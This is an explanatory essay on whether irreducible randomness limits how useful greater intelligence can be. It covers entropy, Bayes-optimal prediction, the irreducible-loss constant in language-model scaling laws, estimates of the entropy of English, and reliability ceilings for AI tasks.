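# Does randomness in the world set a ceiling on useful intelligence?

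## What a ceiling on useful intelligence would mean

A ceiling on useful intelligence is a level of performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed with the information and actions available. The idea comes up in debates about how far artificial intelligence (AI) could surpass people. Some outcomes are impossible to predict, either because the necessary information is missing or because small uncertainties grow until what was known at the start no longer helps. If many important outcomes are like this, a system far more intelligent than any person might perform only a little better than people.

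The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *superintelligence* for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A low ceiling would make such an intellect less formidable than the word suggests. Some people think it would also reduce *takeoff speed*, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### Entropy, and what an agent can observe

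Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If an outcome can take several values, and the i-th value has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) The quantity −log₂ p is a measure of surprise, large for unlikely events and zero for certain ones, and entropy is the average surprise. For a fair coin each side has a surprise of exactly 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprise of 0.15 and tails 3.32, and the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. One can also think of this as storage. A record of a thousand flips of the fair coin takes about 1,000 bits, and a record of a thousand flips of the biased one takes about 470.

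A ceiling depends on conditional entropy, H(Y|X), which is the average uncertainty about an outcome Y that remains after an observer has seen X. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English translation of a work he published in 1814, gives a good example. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white. Someone is about to draw from C. An observer who knows nothing more gives black a chance of one third. An observer who knows that A holds white balls gives it one half, and one who knows that both A and B hold white balls is certain of black.

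In modern units, those three observers have 0.92 bits, 1 bit and 0 bits of uncertainty about the same ball. Learning that A is white makes the observer less sure than before. But A is white only two times in three, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The other third of the time it is black, which leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty, called the conditional entropy, is therefore two thirds of a bit, down from 0.92. In general, an observation can raise uncertainty in a particular case, but never on average.

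Urn C was the same for all three observers. Laplace concluded that probability is relative, partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. Likewise, uncertainty that someone calls irreducible is irreducible only given a certain set of observations. *Environmental entropy* is the uncertainty about outcomes that remains after an agent has used everything it can observe, so an agent with different instruments will face a different amount.

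Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into an *aleatoric* part, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, and an *epistemic* part, which comes from the learner's ignorance and which more data should remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), warn that the division is not absolute, because changing the setting, including which features the learner sees, can turn one kind into the other. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the uncertainty of classifiers, says that collecting more cases reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a hospital predicts strokes from age alone, then beyond a certain number, more patient records will hardly improve the predictions. Adding each patient's blood pressure would still improve them, because some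 of the error that looks like chance comes from not having that measurement.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds a category for uncertainty that no amount of data from the system's usual surroundings can remove, but that a single sample from elsewhere would. In the urn example, if A is white, a person could draw from A forever without learning which of B and C is black, while one draw from B would settle it. So anyone who claims that a task has hit its floor should say what the agent may look at.

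### The best possible prediction

Once the observations are fixed, though, uncertainty about the outcome has a floor. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that no computation on an observation can add information about the outcome. If an agent derives a conclusion Z from X alone, then H(Y|Z) is at least as large as H(Y|X). Thinking harder about X can therefore reduce the agent's uncertainty to H(Y|X), but no lower.

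A predictor that reaches the ceiling is *Bayes-optimal*, which means that no system with the same information could do better on average. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the Bayes-optimal guesser always calls heads and is right 90% of the time. Someone who tries to match the pattern by calling tails on a random tenth of the flips is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). There is also a limit for forecasters who give probabilities. Their score on each flip can be defined as −log₂ of the probability they gave to the side that came up, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives heads 90% averages 0.47 bits a flip, which is the entropy of the coin. One who gives it 50% averages 1 bit, and an overconfident one who gives it 99% averages 0.68. More skill could bring either of them down to 0.47, but no forecaster can average less than that without observing something about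 the flip itself.

Entropy measures missing information. It doesn't measure how hard the available information is to use. The rules of chess determine the result of every position under perfect play, so the conditional entropy of that result is zero for an agent that knows the rules, even though the result can be hard to compute. When a task is difficult mostly because of the computation it requires, randomness sets no ceiling on useful intelligence, although limited computing power may.

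### Headroom, in three games

*Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to sort tasks by their headroom.

Tic-tac-toe has no headroom for a superintelligence to outperform people, because almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, as the best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997. In pinball, neither a person nor any machine can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, because the motion is chaotic and tiny differences in the ball's path grow too fast. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that headroom can be small because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that even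 a superintelligence would be bad at it.

Chaos prevents a pinball player from planning many bounces ahead, but the player's score depends on more than that. AI Impacts notes that a machine could still beat people by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. Most real work presumably mixes all three games, with some routine steps, some hard reasoning, and some waiting to see what happens.

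A ceiling also differs from *diminishing returns*, where each further unit of intelligence or computing power adds less than the last. Suppose a score rises by one point with every doubling of computing power. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 then adds only as much as going from 1 to 2, so returns fall steeply, but the score has no upper limit. Now suppose the score is 100 × (1 − 1/c) for c units of computing power. It reaches 90 at 10 units and 99 at 100 units, and it never passes 100. An observer who saw only a short stretch of either curve might struggle to tell which one it was.

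The literature does not always distinguish ceilings from diminishing returns. Heninger and Johnson move from one to the other within a paragraph, although they do observe that trying to forecast a chaotic system further ahead by measuring it more finely brings logarithmic returns, as in the doubling example. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argued that detailed prediction, and hence high skill, helps mainly in short-term tasks, while long-term goals depend on rules of thumb. They pointed to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replied that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can itself be very difficult, so the skill needed for the best possible performance need not be low, but the marginal benefit of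 intelligence falls. The Swedish pattern might also arise if chief executives trade intelligence off against something else they need, such as charisma. I find the reply persuasive as far as it goes, but it concedes that an extra unit of intelligence may add less in such jobs, which matters for takeoff.

### From Laplace to Lawrence

The opposite intuition, that enough intelligence could do almost anything, also has a source in Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could analyse all of it. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson quote the passage as the classic statement of why a superintelligence might seem unbounded, since in a world that regular, a clever enough agent could exploit the regularity in any domain.

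Laplace thought that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this intelligence, and he went on to explain why people need probability. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, emphasizes this in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), where he calls the all-knowing intelligence a straw man. Perfect prediction would require the laws of nature, the data and the computing power, any of which may be lacking. More intelligence helps with computation and probably with finding laws. It helps with data only to the extent that the agent can collect it.

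Lawrence had argued for a limit in 2016, in a critical review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He compared intelligence to machining, in which engineers long ago used tools to make better tools and achieved far greater precision than the human hand could, but never infinitely fine tolerances. He expected intelligence to follow the same pattern. An agent cannot simulate the world exactly, because the complexity of an exact simulation grows exponentially, so it has to rely on simplified models. These models differ from the world in unknown ways, and the errors accumulate as the agent looks further ahead, until the predictions become useless past some horizon. Lawrence wrote that reducing this model uncertainty takes exponentially more computation, so speeding up a mind would not help much.

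Lawrence gave no proof that the resources required grow exponentially, and appealed instead to the experience of people who work with time series. Even if he is right, exponential growth implies only diminishing returns, and only the claim about infinite precision describes a ceiling. He thought progress would saturate somewhere, but he tended to agree with Bostrom that the saturation point was far above human level, which is a large concession. He only doubted that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggested, since machines were already far better than people at tasks such as weather prediction.

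Lawrence's tone has since hardened. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) compares the promise of superintelligence to that of a perpetual motion machine, though a footnote narrows the target to a "superintelligence singularity". The comparison would be strong if intelligence had its own version of the second law of thermodynamics. Landauer's principle, a known physical limit, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that minimum, one watt would power about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures a second, so the principle gives little reason to expect a ceiling near human level. Lawrence wrote in January 2026 that he did not know whether a wider impossibility theorem existed, and he still posed it as a question in his October talk, *Information and Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2026).

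### The argument as a chain

Getting from randomness to a slow takeoff takes several steps:

1. Outcomes are partly random, given what an agent can observe.
2. So there is a limit to how good a prediction can be.
3. So there is a limit to how good a decision can be.
4. People are already near that limit.
5. So more intelligence adds little.
6. So takeoff is slow.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Some tasks, like chess or proving a theorem, involve no randomness of the relevant kind. Where there is randomness, measuring something new may raise the limit on how accurately an agent can predict. A limit on prediction constrains decisions only where a better prediction would change what the agent does. Someone betting a fixed stake at even odds on each flip of the 90/10 coin should bet on heads every time. They should do the same if the chance of heads were 60% or 99%, so a more precise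 estimate of the coin's bias wouldn't help them. Knowing which flips will come up tails would help, because they could bet on tails for those flips and stop losing one bet in ten. An agent can also sometimes make the future easier to predict, as the pinball player does by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the board.

The claim that people are near the limit is an empirical one that does not follow from the preceding argument, and the answer could easily differ between weather, wars and software. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that the limits on prediction are real but argues, against Lawrence, that their existence does not show that humans are particularly close to them. Even where people are close, a small improvement can add up when it is used repeatedly. Someone who calls 51% of even-money bets correctly does only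 slightly better than a coin toss, but expects to gain 2% of the stake on every bet and can keep betting.

Inferring takeoff speed from a ceiling on useful intelligence confuses how capable AI can become with how fast it improves. An AI system might reach a low ceiling within weeks, or take decades to approach a high one. Sotala likewise notes that limits to prediction do not imply a long passage from subhuman to superhuman ability. Someone who rejects every claim about ceilings could still expect a slow takeoff if returns to intelligence diminish fast enough or computing power runs short.

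## The constant term in scaling laws

For most tasks, nobody knows how large the environmental entropy is. Researchers have tried hardest to estimate it for text. They train language models of many sizes to predict what comes next and find that the errors fall along a smooth curve that seems to level off above zero. Many people take this level to be the randomness of language itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, equates it with the entropy of natural text.

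### Loss as entropy plus divergence

A language model reads some text, called the context, and gives a probability to every possible next token. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the same scoring rule used for the coin forecasters.

Suppose that in some context the next token is i with true probability pᵢ, and the model gives it probability qᵢ. The expected loss is

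L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ log pᵢ splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the truth and the model. It is never negative. Since log x is at most x − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

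For each forecaster of the 90/10 coin, the divergence is their score minus the coin's entropy. It was 0.53 bits for the forecaster who always said 50% and 0.21 bits for the overconfident one who said 99%.

Averaged over contexts, a language model's loss equals the conditional entropy H(Y|X) plus the average divergence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the first term the irreducible loss and the second the reducible loss. Even an omniscient predictor, one that knows the process generating the data, has a loss equal to the conditional entropy (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024, *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*).

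The identity is exact, but experiments measure only the sum. Splitting a loss of, say, 2 nats into entropy and divergence would require the true probabilities, which nobody has for English. If the divergence shrinks in a regular way as models grow, though, one can fit a scaling law to the measured losses and estimate the part that stays constant.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which also introduced a model called Chinchilla. It has the form

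L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five quantities come from fitting the formula to the final losses of several hundred training runs.

The term A/N^α is the loss from the network's limited size, and it would remain even with unlimited data. The term B/D^β is the loss from training on a finite amount of text. E is the loss that remains when both N and D are unlimited, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". In the identity, E stands for H(Y|X), and the sum of the other two terms stands for the divergence.

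Theory gives some reason to expect terms of roughly this shape. Jeon and Van Roy proved a bound on the reducible loss for data generated by an infinitely wide network, with one part that shrinks with more data and another that shrinks with a wider model. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) models text as a mixture of a few common patterns and very many rare ones, where the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to k^−a. In this model, a network learns the common patterns first. More parameters let it store more of the rare ones, and more data lets it see more of them. The reducible loss is the combined frequency of the patterns it has not yet learned, which falls as a power of N or D. If a is 1.5, for instance, the data term falls as D^(−1/3), so ten times the data cuts it by a little more than half. However, Zou and colleagues define E as the entropy of the data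 at the outset, so their theory describes how the loss approaches that floor but not how high the floor is.

The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the size term is 0.084, the data term is 0.163, and the predicted loss is about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the two terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so this improvement takes about a hundred times as much compute.

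On these figures, E made up 87% of Chinchilla's loss, and a hundredfold increase in compute would remove only half of the rest. A loss of 1.69 nats is the uncertainty of a choice among about 5.4 equally likely tokens (e^1.69), while Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to about 7. By 2022, then, language models might seem to have come most of the way to perfect prediction.

Two years later, though, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the plots and found that the published formula did not fit the data (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). The original optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding the coefficients for print had biased the predictions. The confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500.

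The refit put E at about 1.82. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times as much data, which would take a hundred times the compute. If the refit is right, no amount of compute could reach that loss.

For years, people could use the formula without an accurate value of E, because its purpose was to show how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. E is the same for every split, so it drops out of that calculation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the advice on dividing compute holds up well.

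### Extrapolating to infinity

No experiment has come close to the scale needed to measure E directly. With the 2022 coefficients, bringing the predicted loss within 0.01 nats of E would take roughly 280 trillion parameters and 360 quadrillion tokens, or about a billion times Chinchilla's training compute. Researchers instead estimate E from the slight bend in the loss curve at far smaller scales.

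The bend is also hard to separate from the slope. A pure power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and adding a constant makes it curve. Over a limited range, a steep power law with a large constant looks much like a shallow one with a small constant. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared fits with and without the constant on six models from the Pythia family, a set of open models that differ mainly in size. Leaving out the constant changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times worse. This is good evidence that the curve bends. But measuring the exponent by subtracting the constant, E, from the loss requires a very accurate value of E, which usually comes from the same fit.

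The formula may also be wrong at large scales. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Chinchilla's form to small runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Theorists also disagree about the form. Zou and colleagues and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) both derive a reducible loss that depends on the larger of the two terms rather than their sum. The choice of form would hardly matter for interpolating between runs, but estimating E requires extrapolating far beyond them.

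Some researchers now treat E as an uncertain input. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, fitted floors of 0.607 for text and 0.403 for mixed data. It then moved each floor away from its best-fit value and refitted everything else to see how far the results shifted. It defines E as the conditional entropy that follows from a given data distribution and prediction objective, which is a more careful description than the one from 2022.

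### Two constants from the same runs

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) shows most clearly how much depends on the assumed curve. Luo, Zheng and colleagues trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code, and fitted two laws to the results. Chinchilla's formula uses the same exponents at every scale. Farseer, a more flexible law proposed in *Predictable Scale* (2025), lets the benefit of extra data depend on the size of the model.

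Chinchilla's form gave a constant of 0.2193, while Farseer's gave about 0.0000008, which is zero for practical purposes. Yet the two curves fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.03% for Chinchilla's and 0.82% for Farseer's. On three larger runs outside the fit, Farseer's predictions were off by 0.1% to 1.0%, compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for Chinchilla's.

Farseer's better predictions are evidence against Chinchilla's form for code, and therefore against its floor of 0.2193. They are much weaker evidence for a floor of zero, because the three larger runs had losses of about 0.25 to 0.26, and many curves could pass through those points and flatten out below them. A direct test of the higher floor looks feasible. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens of code would have a loss of about 0.24 under Chinchilla's form and 0.21 under Farseer's, according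 to the published coefficients. A loss of 0.21 would rule out a floor of 0.2193, but not a lower one such as 0.15 or 0.05.

Luo and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the limit is near zero. A model with a window of 4,096 tokens predicts the last token from the 4,095 before it. A sequence that long almost certainly occurs only once in the training data, so only one token follows it there, and the empirical entropy of the next token is zero.

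This argument concerns the record, not the process that produced it. Someone who memorizes a record of a thousand flips of the 90/10 coin can recite it without error, but the next flip is still uncertain by 0.47 bits. Similarly, a model that memorized its training set could reach zero loss on it and still predict new code badly. Luo and colleagues measured their losses on a separate private codebase, where memorizing the training set would not help. Code might have a very low floor because so much of it is repetitive, but the uniqueness of long sequences doesn't show that.

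### The entropy of English

In 1951, long before there were language models, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to measure the entropy of English by using people as the predictors. A person read a passage up to some point and guessed the next character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. A second person who always made the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the whole passage from these numbers alone, so the passage contains no more information than the numbers do. Good guessers are often right the first time, so the list of numbers is very repetitive and its entropy is low.

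Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) give Shannon's estimate of the entropy of English as about 1 bit per character in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.8 bits, so English is about 80% redundant. De Giuli (2026) gives 1.3 bits for contexts of roughly 100 characters in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*.

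Shannon thought the entropy had more or less levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fitted a different curve equally well, in which the entropy after n characters falls in proportion to 1/√n and so has no floor above zero. Experiments with human guessers and short passages could not determine which curve was right.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, replaced the human guessers with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the average code length, also called the cross-entropy loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the next piece of text using the model's probabilities. On a large collection of web pages, the code length was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters, though much more slowly than Hilberg's curve suggests. Poems were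 harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their code length seemed to level off.

A code length is only an upper bound on the entropy, so part of the decline could come from models that make poor use of the first thousand characters and catch up later. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often pairs of characters occurred at a given distance, and found a small but measurable dependence between characters thousands of positions apart. Distant context therefore probably does carry information about what comes next, but the curve is still falling at 10,000 characters and could be approaching either zero or a positive limit such as 0.4 bits.

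*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that more context can never raise the average entropy of the next token. This is because an observation never raises uncertainty on average. So there is no single entropy of English for E to match, and a model that sees 500 characters has a different floor from one that sees 10,000.

A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces a higher loss per token for the same quality of prediction, so only losses per character or per byte are comparable across tokenizers. In plain English text, a character is nearly always one byte. Chinchilla's constant of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.44 bits per token, which is 0.61 bits per character if a token averages four characters and 0.49 if it averages five. The entropy rate also depends on the kind of text. Zhong and colleagues found lower rates in children's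 stories than in fiction, and the highest rates in poetry.

### An estimate from 2026

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published more recent estimates in November 2026. For educational web pages, with 512 bytes of context, they extrapolated the losses of public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they tested, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If that floor is accurate, the model was within 0.045 bits per byte of the best possible prediction. They tested no closed models, so the strongest systems may already be closer to the floor, or below it.

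The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, for web text from August 2026 with up to 1,024 tokens of context. This is about a quarter lower than the other figure, but the text and the amount of context both differ, and their separate effects are unknown. The ranking of models also changed: DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss on the recent text, at 0.334 nats per byte (0.48 bits), but its loss of 0.682 bits on the educational pages, with their short context, was clearly worse than Kimi's.

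To test how precisely the data determined the floor for recent text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a range of values and refitted the rest of the law each time. Every floor between 0.260 and 0.352 nats fitted acceptably. Some of these floors were above the loss of 0.334 nats that DeepSeek's model had already achieved, so they capped the range at 0.334. Within the remaining range, the best model could be right at the floor or as much as 0.074 nats above it, which would be more than a fifth of its loss. They call the uncertainty in the floor the most important limitation of their results.

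In one comparison they also used an older estimate, which put the floor at 0.437 nats per byte for C4, a widely used collection of web pages from 2019. In their table of measured losses, GLM-4.5-Base, another open model, has a lower loss of 0.417 on that collection. Either the estimate was too high or the model had seen some of those pages in training. Both explanations are plausible and give good reason to be careful with claims that a model is close to the floor.

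### A constant without randomness

A fitted constant can also appear where there is nothing random to predict. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers use to interpret language models, are an example. An autoencoder's input is a long list of numbers, the model's internal activations at some point. It describes them using a few of its many units, then reconstructs them from that description. The target is the same as the input, so the target's conditional entropy given the input is zero.

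In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 16 million units on activations from GPT-4. They found that adding a constant to the scaling law made it fit substantially better, and wrote that they had not initially seen why there should be one. In their fitted law, the constant depends on how many units may be active at once. It is about 0.20 with 32 active units and about 0.18 with 128, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation.

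An infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active unit, because it could have a separate unit for each possible activation and switch on the right one. Gao and colleagues mention this as a reason not to treat reconstruction as the real goal. So in this case the true floor for unlimited size is zero, while the fitted law gives 0.20.

They suggest that the activations contain some unstructured noise, which an autoencoder captures only extremely slowly as it grows. Such a component is easy to mistake for a constant. A term that shrinks as N^−0.02, for example, falls by only 13% when N grows a thousandfold, although it eventually approaches zero. If language contains regularities that today's networks learn that slowly, a scaling law fitted to text would include them in E too.

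Some evidence suggests that the reducible loss in language models has parts that shrink at different speeds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained several copies of the same model from different random starting points and combined their predictions, which removed some of the error. The part they could remove declined more slowly with model size than the rest. They also compared a law with a single power of N against one that adds two powers. The two laws predicted losses about equally well, so we can't yet tell from data at current scales which curve to extrapolate.

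### What the constant can and cannot be said to measure

A model's loss on text it has not seen is an upper bound on the entropy of that text, apart from sampling error. A better model can therefore show that a proposed floor is too high. But no set of measured losses can establish that the entropy is at least, say, 0.5 bits per character, because that is a claim about every possible predictor, including those that nobody has built.

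E is a forecast of where the loss would end up if one kind of model, with one tokenizer, one context length and one body of text, kept following the fitted curve forever. It will be too high if it includes errors that larger or different models would slowly remove, and too low if the real curve flattens earlier than the formula predicts, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. E is still useful over the range where people have tested the formula, since leaving it out makes the fit much worse, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measured property of language.

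Some of the entropy is clearly real. A news report on a lottery draw contains numbers that nobody could work out from the opening sentence. But even this uncertainty depends on the context, since a model that could look up the official results would not have it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides the floor for a task into a part that better context could remove and a subjective part that would remain even then. Adding parameters or training data reduces neither part.

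There is therefore a limit to how well text can be predicted from a fixed context, so the second link in the chain from randomness to a slow takeoff holds for text. Whether it also limits what a model can do is a separate question. The limit's value is still very uncertain, and anyone who argues that language models are nearly as good as they can get because their loss is close to E is relying on the least certain number in the formula.

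## Does a floor on prediction loss limit what a model can do?

If a model's loss equalled the entropy of text, no other system could predict text better from the same context. Another system might still write better software or prove harder theorems, depending on how much those tasks have in common with predicting text.

### The reliability ceiling

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (July 2026), Subhabrata Majumdar makes the most direct case that entropy does limit what a model can do. Majumdar describes a task by three random quantities. X is the prompt, Y is the target output, and C is information that bears on the output but is missing from the prompt, such as a preference the user never mentioned. The task's reliability ceiling is

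R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the mutual information, the average amount by which the prompt reduces uncertainty about the output. The ceiling is 1 if the prompt determines the output and 0 if the two are independent.

For example, a company asks a model which of four suppliers should fill an order. Before anyone looks at the order form, all four are equally likely, so H(Y) is 2 bits. The form rules out two of them and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so R* is one half.

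Majumdar's first theorem is that no model's output can carry more than a fraction R* of the information needed to specify Y. The proof applies the data processing inequality to a model that sees X but not C, and it doesn't depend on the model's size, design or training data. Any model that reads only the order form can do no better than chance at choosing between two suppliers.

The shortfall, 1 − R*, has two parts. The *resolvable gap* comes from facts that exist but are missing from the prompt. If the company's database shows that only one of the two suppliers has stock, a model that can search the database has a ceiling of 1. A second theorem is that extra context can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap. The *subjective gap* comes from information that has no fixed value. If either supplier would do and the manager will pick one on a whim, the model can't look up which one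 it will be.

Majumdar concludes that the limit depends on the kind of work. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code have a ceiling of 1. Factual questions and medical diagnosis can reach 1 in principle, once the model has enough documents or test results. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a floor on loss that neither scale nor context removes. Majumdar advises firms that need a lower loss to redefine the task so that a person handles the subjective part.

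As an illustration, Majumdar compared public benchmarks on which the five best models had nearly equal scores. Those scores were close to perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, but models trained in similar ways on similar data could also have similar scores well below any real limit.

Majumdar also considers how errors build up in long outputs. If each token has at least a probability ε of making an acceptable output unacceptable, the chance that the output is still acceptable after L tokens is at most e^(−εL). With ε at 0.001, this upper limit is about 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. But ε depends on the model's skill as well as on the task, so a better model can lower it. Majumdar also proves that using a checker to catch mistakes along the way slows the decline, and expects this to work well for code, where many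 rules are local, and badly for poetry.

### Matching an answer and doing the task

The first theorem is correct, but it concerns information about one particular Y. In a collection of text, Y is whatever somebody happened to write, and most users don't need a model to reproduce that text.

Suppose a question has one correct answer, and people phrase that answer in 32 equally common ways. The entropy of the response is then 5 bits, all of it about wording. More generally, if W is the exact wording and M is its meaning, then

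H(W|X) = H(M|X) + H(W|M,X)

A language model's loss includes both uncertainty about what to say (the first term) and uncertainty about how this writer would say it (the second), but usually only the first can make an answer wrong. A model could have a loss of 5 bits on every such question and still answer all of them correctly.

Majumdar acknowledges this for code. Many programs satisfy the same specification, so the entropy of the tokens is above zero, but the ceiling is 1 if the program only has to pass its tests. The same reasoning weakens the conclusion about creative writing. If a reader would enjoy any of a million stories, uncertainty about which one a particular author would have written does not limit how good the model's story can be. Some uncertainty about the reader's taste may remain, but a better writer could still please readers more often.

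One of the paper's own results shows how much depends on what counts as acceptable. Let F be the probability that a model's output is acceptable. Then

1 − F ≥ (H(Y) − log 2N) / (L log V) − R*

where L is the length of the output in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, and N is the largest number of target answers that a single output could acceptably replace. Take an answer of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, so that L log V is 320 bits, and suppose that H(Y) is 200 bits and R* is 0.1. If only an exact match will do, N is 1, and every model must fail at least 52% of the time. If N is 2^180, the right-hand side is negative and the bound rules out nothing.

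### Small differences in an average

Loss is also an average over tokens, and most tokens have little effect on whether the work succeeds. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a decisive step, such as the choice of method in a proof. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that token by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but lowers the mean loss by only 0.0002 nats. If a project needs ten such steps, the chance of getting them all right rises from one in ten billion to 35%.

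By comparison, the floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated for recent web text was uncertain by 0.074 nats per byte, or roughly 0.3 nats per token, which is more than a thousand times the improvement in this example. A model could go from useless to useful at the project with no apparent change in its distance from the floor.

Figures per byte can also make a model seem closer to perfect than it is. Kimi is about 0.044 bits per byte above its fitted floor on educational web pages, which adds up to 44 bits over a passage of 1,000 bytes. A perfect predictor would typically give such a passage 2^44 (about 18 trillion) times the probability that the model gives it. Raising the probability of one decisive step from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 3.2 bits, so 44 bits would be enough to do this for about 14 steps per passage. The 44 bits could equally consist of slightly better guesses about commas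 and synonyms, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much useful skill is missing.

It would help to know which tokens models could still predict better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by difficulty and measured how much models with different random starting points disagreed about them. The disagreement shrank more slowly with model size on the harder tokens, so those tokens accounted for a growing share of it. But a token can be hard to predict because it requires reasoning or because it is the name of an obscure village. In the theory of Zou and colleagues, the reducible loss comes from rare patterns that a network has not yet learned, with no distinction between these two cases.

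Predicting a model's ability from its loss is reputed to be unreliable, and some researchers now avoid it. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) modelled benchmark performance directly from the training budget. They found that when the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks. This method doesn't require an estimate of the entropy of text.

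### Gwern and the last bits

The essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the final improvements in loss are the most valuable. In his account, an untrained model has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Each further gain is smaller and requires more understanding.

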